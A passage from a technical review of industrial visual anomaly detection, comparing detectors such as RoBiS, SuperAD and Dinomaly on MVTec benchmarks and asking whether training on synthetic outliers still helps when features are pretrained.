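| PatchCore | No | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| DSR | Yes, among features | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| SimpleNet | Yes, among features | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| MSFlow | No | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| SuperAD | No | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| ASEG | Yes, in one of two combined detectors | 50.4 | 44.5 |
| RoBiS | No | 51.0 | 46.5 |

Within each generation of detectors, those trained with synthetic outliers do not consistently outperform the others. SuperAD needs no training and compares DINOv2 features with stored normal ones, much as PatchCore does with older features. ASEG, which includes GLASS, a detector built around synthetic anomalies, finished between SuperAD and RoBiS. The winning entry, ISVL, scored 53.8 and 51.4.

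Better features explain only part of the jump between the generations. The entry described in *RoBiS* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also cuts each large photograph into overlapping windows so that small defects stay visible. Sharpening the outlines with a general segmentation model raised its score on the public test images from 34.4 to 46.9. PatchCore used neither step, and its very low score partly reflects a badly placed threshold.

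RoBiS adds noise to its training images and changes their exposure, but it treats the results as normal, whereas UNODE's pool uses noise to make outliers. RoBiS's choice is more sensible for a dataset where the lighting changes but the product doesn't, and it brought a gain of 1.9 points on the public images.

All the detectors fail on some products. On cans, RoBiS scored 1.9 and none of the older detectors did better than 5.0. On wall plugs, which lie in overlapping heaps, RoBiS scored 14.4, compared with 87.5 on fabric. *RoBiS* reports that more than a fifth of the dataset's anomalies cover fewer than 281 pixels, and the smallest covers five, in images of several million pixels. *SuperAD* (2025) also cites the large variation among normal cans as a cause. A better choice of synthetic outlier wouldn't obviously solve either problem.

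### Detectors that use pretrained features alone

The strongest argument against synthetic outliers may be that industrial inspection can now do without them. The table gives image-level AUROC on MVTec AD.

| Detector | Normal images per product | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CutPaste, three-way, from scratch (2021) | All | 95.2 |
| PatchCore (2021) | All | 99.1 |
| Dinomaly (2025) | All | 99.6 |
| Dinomaly2 (2025) | 8 | 98.7 |
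| Dual-scale patch matching (2026) | 1 | 96.4 |
| Dual-scale patch matching (2026) | 16 | 98.9 |

*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) also reports 97.4% on VisA, again from eight images. The last two rows come from *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026), whose detector compares DINOv2 features and involves no training. With a single photograph of a good product, it does better than CutPaste did with the whole training set. Comparing features has a clear advantage for unfamiliar faults, because nobody has to guess what they will look like.

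It is less clear whether synthetic outliers still add anything to detectors of this quality. On MVTec AD, they have hardly any room to help. CutPaste training added only 0.3 points to well-chosen pretrained features. The final model in *Improving Anomaly Detection with Foundation-Model Synthesis and Wavelet-Domain Attention* scored 99.0%, compared with 99.1% for ordinary PatchCore.

The gains are larger where there is more room for improvement. FITYMI's generated images added about eight points to a pretrained network on one-class CIFAR-10. In the street scenes, training on the full set of painted objects raised Grounding DINO from 48.3 to 54.3 on RoadObstacle and from 19.5 to 29.3 on RoadAnomaly. Random outliers also helped classifiers that use DINOv2 features. Synthetic outliers can therefore still help when features are pretrained, but the clear gains come from new objects and from classifiers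 that had little else to learn from.

Detectors that use pretrained features also fail in some cases. PatchCore does poorly on logical anomalies because each patch of a wrongly assembled product can look normal. AnomalyCLIP relies on CLIP and is given no example images of the product, so it has no information about how many pushpins belong in a box, and its performance was close to chance. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* reports that changing the background can alter the ranking of detectors.

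Changes in lighting and camera position hurt detectors most, including some trained on synthetic outliers. CSAD and SALAD train on synthetic outliers but score a new image partly by its distance from normal ones, and both lost about 30 points or more under mixed conditions. Two-thirds of SALAD's loss came from its scores shifting with the lighting and zoom, so that a dark image of a good product could get a higher anomaly score than a bright image of a faulty one. A separate threshold for each condition could fix that. Most of CSAD's loss remained even among images taken under the same condition, where a new threshold can't help. The classifier trained on edited images lost less than one point, even though its training included no brightness or zoom changes. This is the best evidence so far for training on synthetic outliers rather than comparing images with normal ones, although it comes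 from one benchmark with simulated changes.

The detectors called untrained still use features from DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned from enormous collections of photographs that surely include cats and ships. These models have therefore already been trained on images of most of the animals that such a detector is supposed to flag as unfamiliar. The comparison is fairer for factory defects, and fairest for data that such collections barely cover. On brain scans, for example, UNODE did much better than PatchCore even when trained from scratch.

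### Results that would change minds

Researchers disagree about whether synthetic outliers teach a network what is normal or help only when they resemble the real ones, and MVTec LOCO could test this. They could take one detector, fix the CutPaste settings on MVTec AD, and train it on MVTec LOCO with and without pasted patches. The test should focus on faults that no patch from the same image can produce, such as a bottle of cherry juice with an orange on its label. (A missing pushpin is a worse test, because a patch of background can cover a pushpin.) If training on patches improved detection of mismatched labels by more than the variation between runs, that would be evidence against the resemblance view. If it improved only the detection of scratches and dents, supporters of CutPaste would have to give up the claim that broken continuity teaches something more general.

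Researchers could run a similar test with the list of 20 violations per product by removing every edit that takes a part away, training on the rest, and measuring how well the classifier finds real products with parts missing. Unlike the street-scene experiment, this test would leave out a whole kind of fault rather than just some of the objects.

If synthetic outliers, with settings fixed beforehand, improved a detector like SuperAD on the hidden labels of MVTec AD 2 without causing more false alarms under new lighting, that would be good reason to reject the view that pretrained features are enough. If they failed both there and on medical scans, where pretrained features are weakest and synthetic outliers have the most to offer, that would cast doubt on the value of synthetic outliers.
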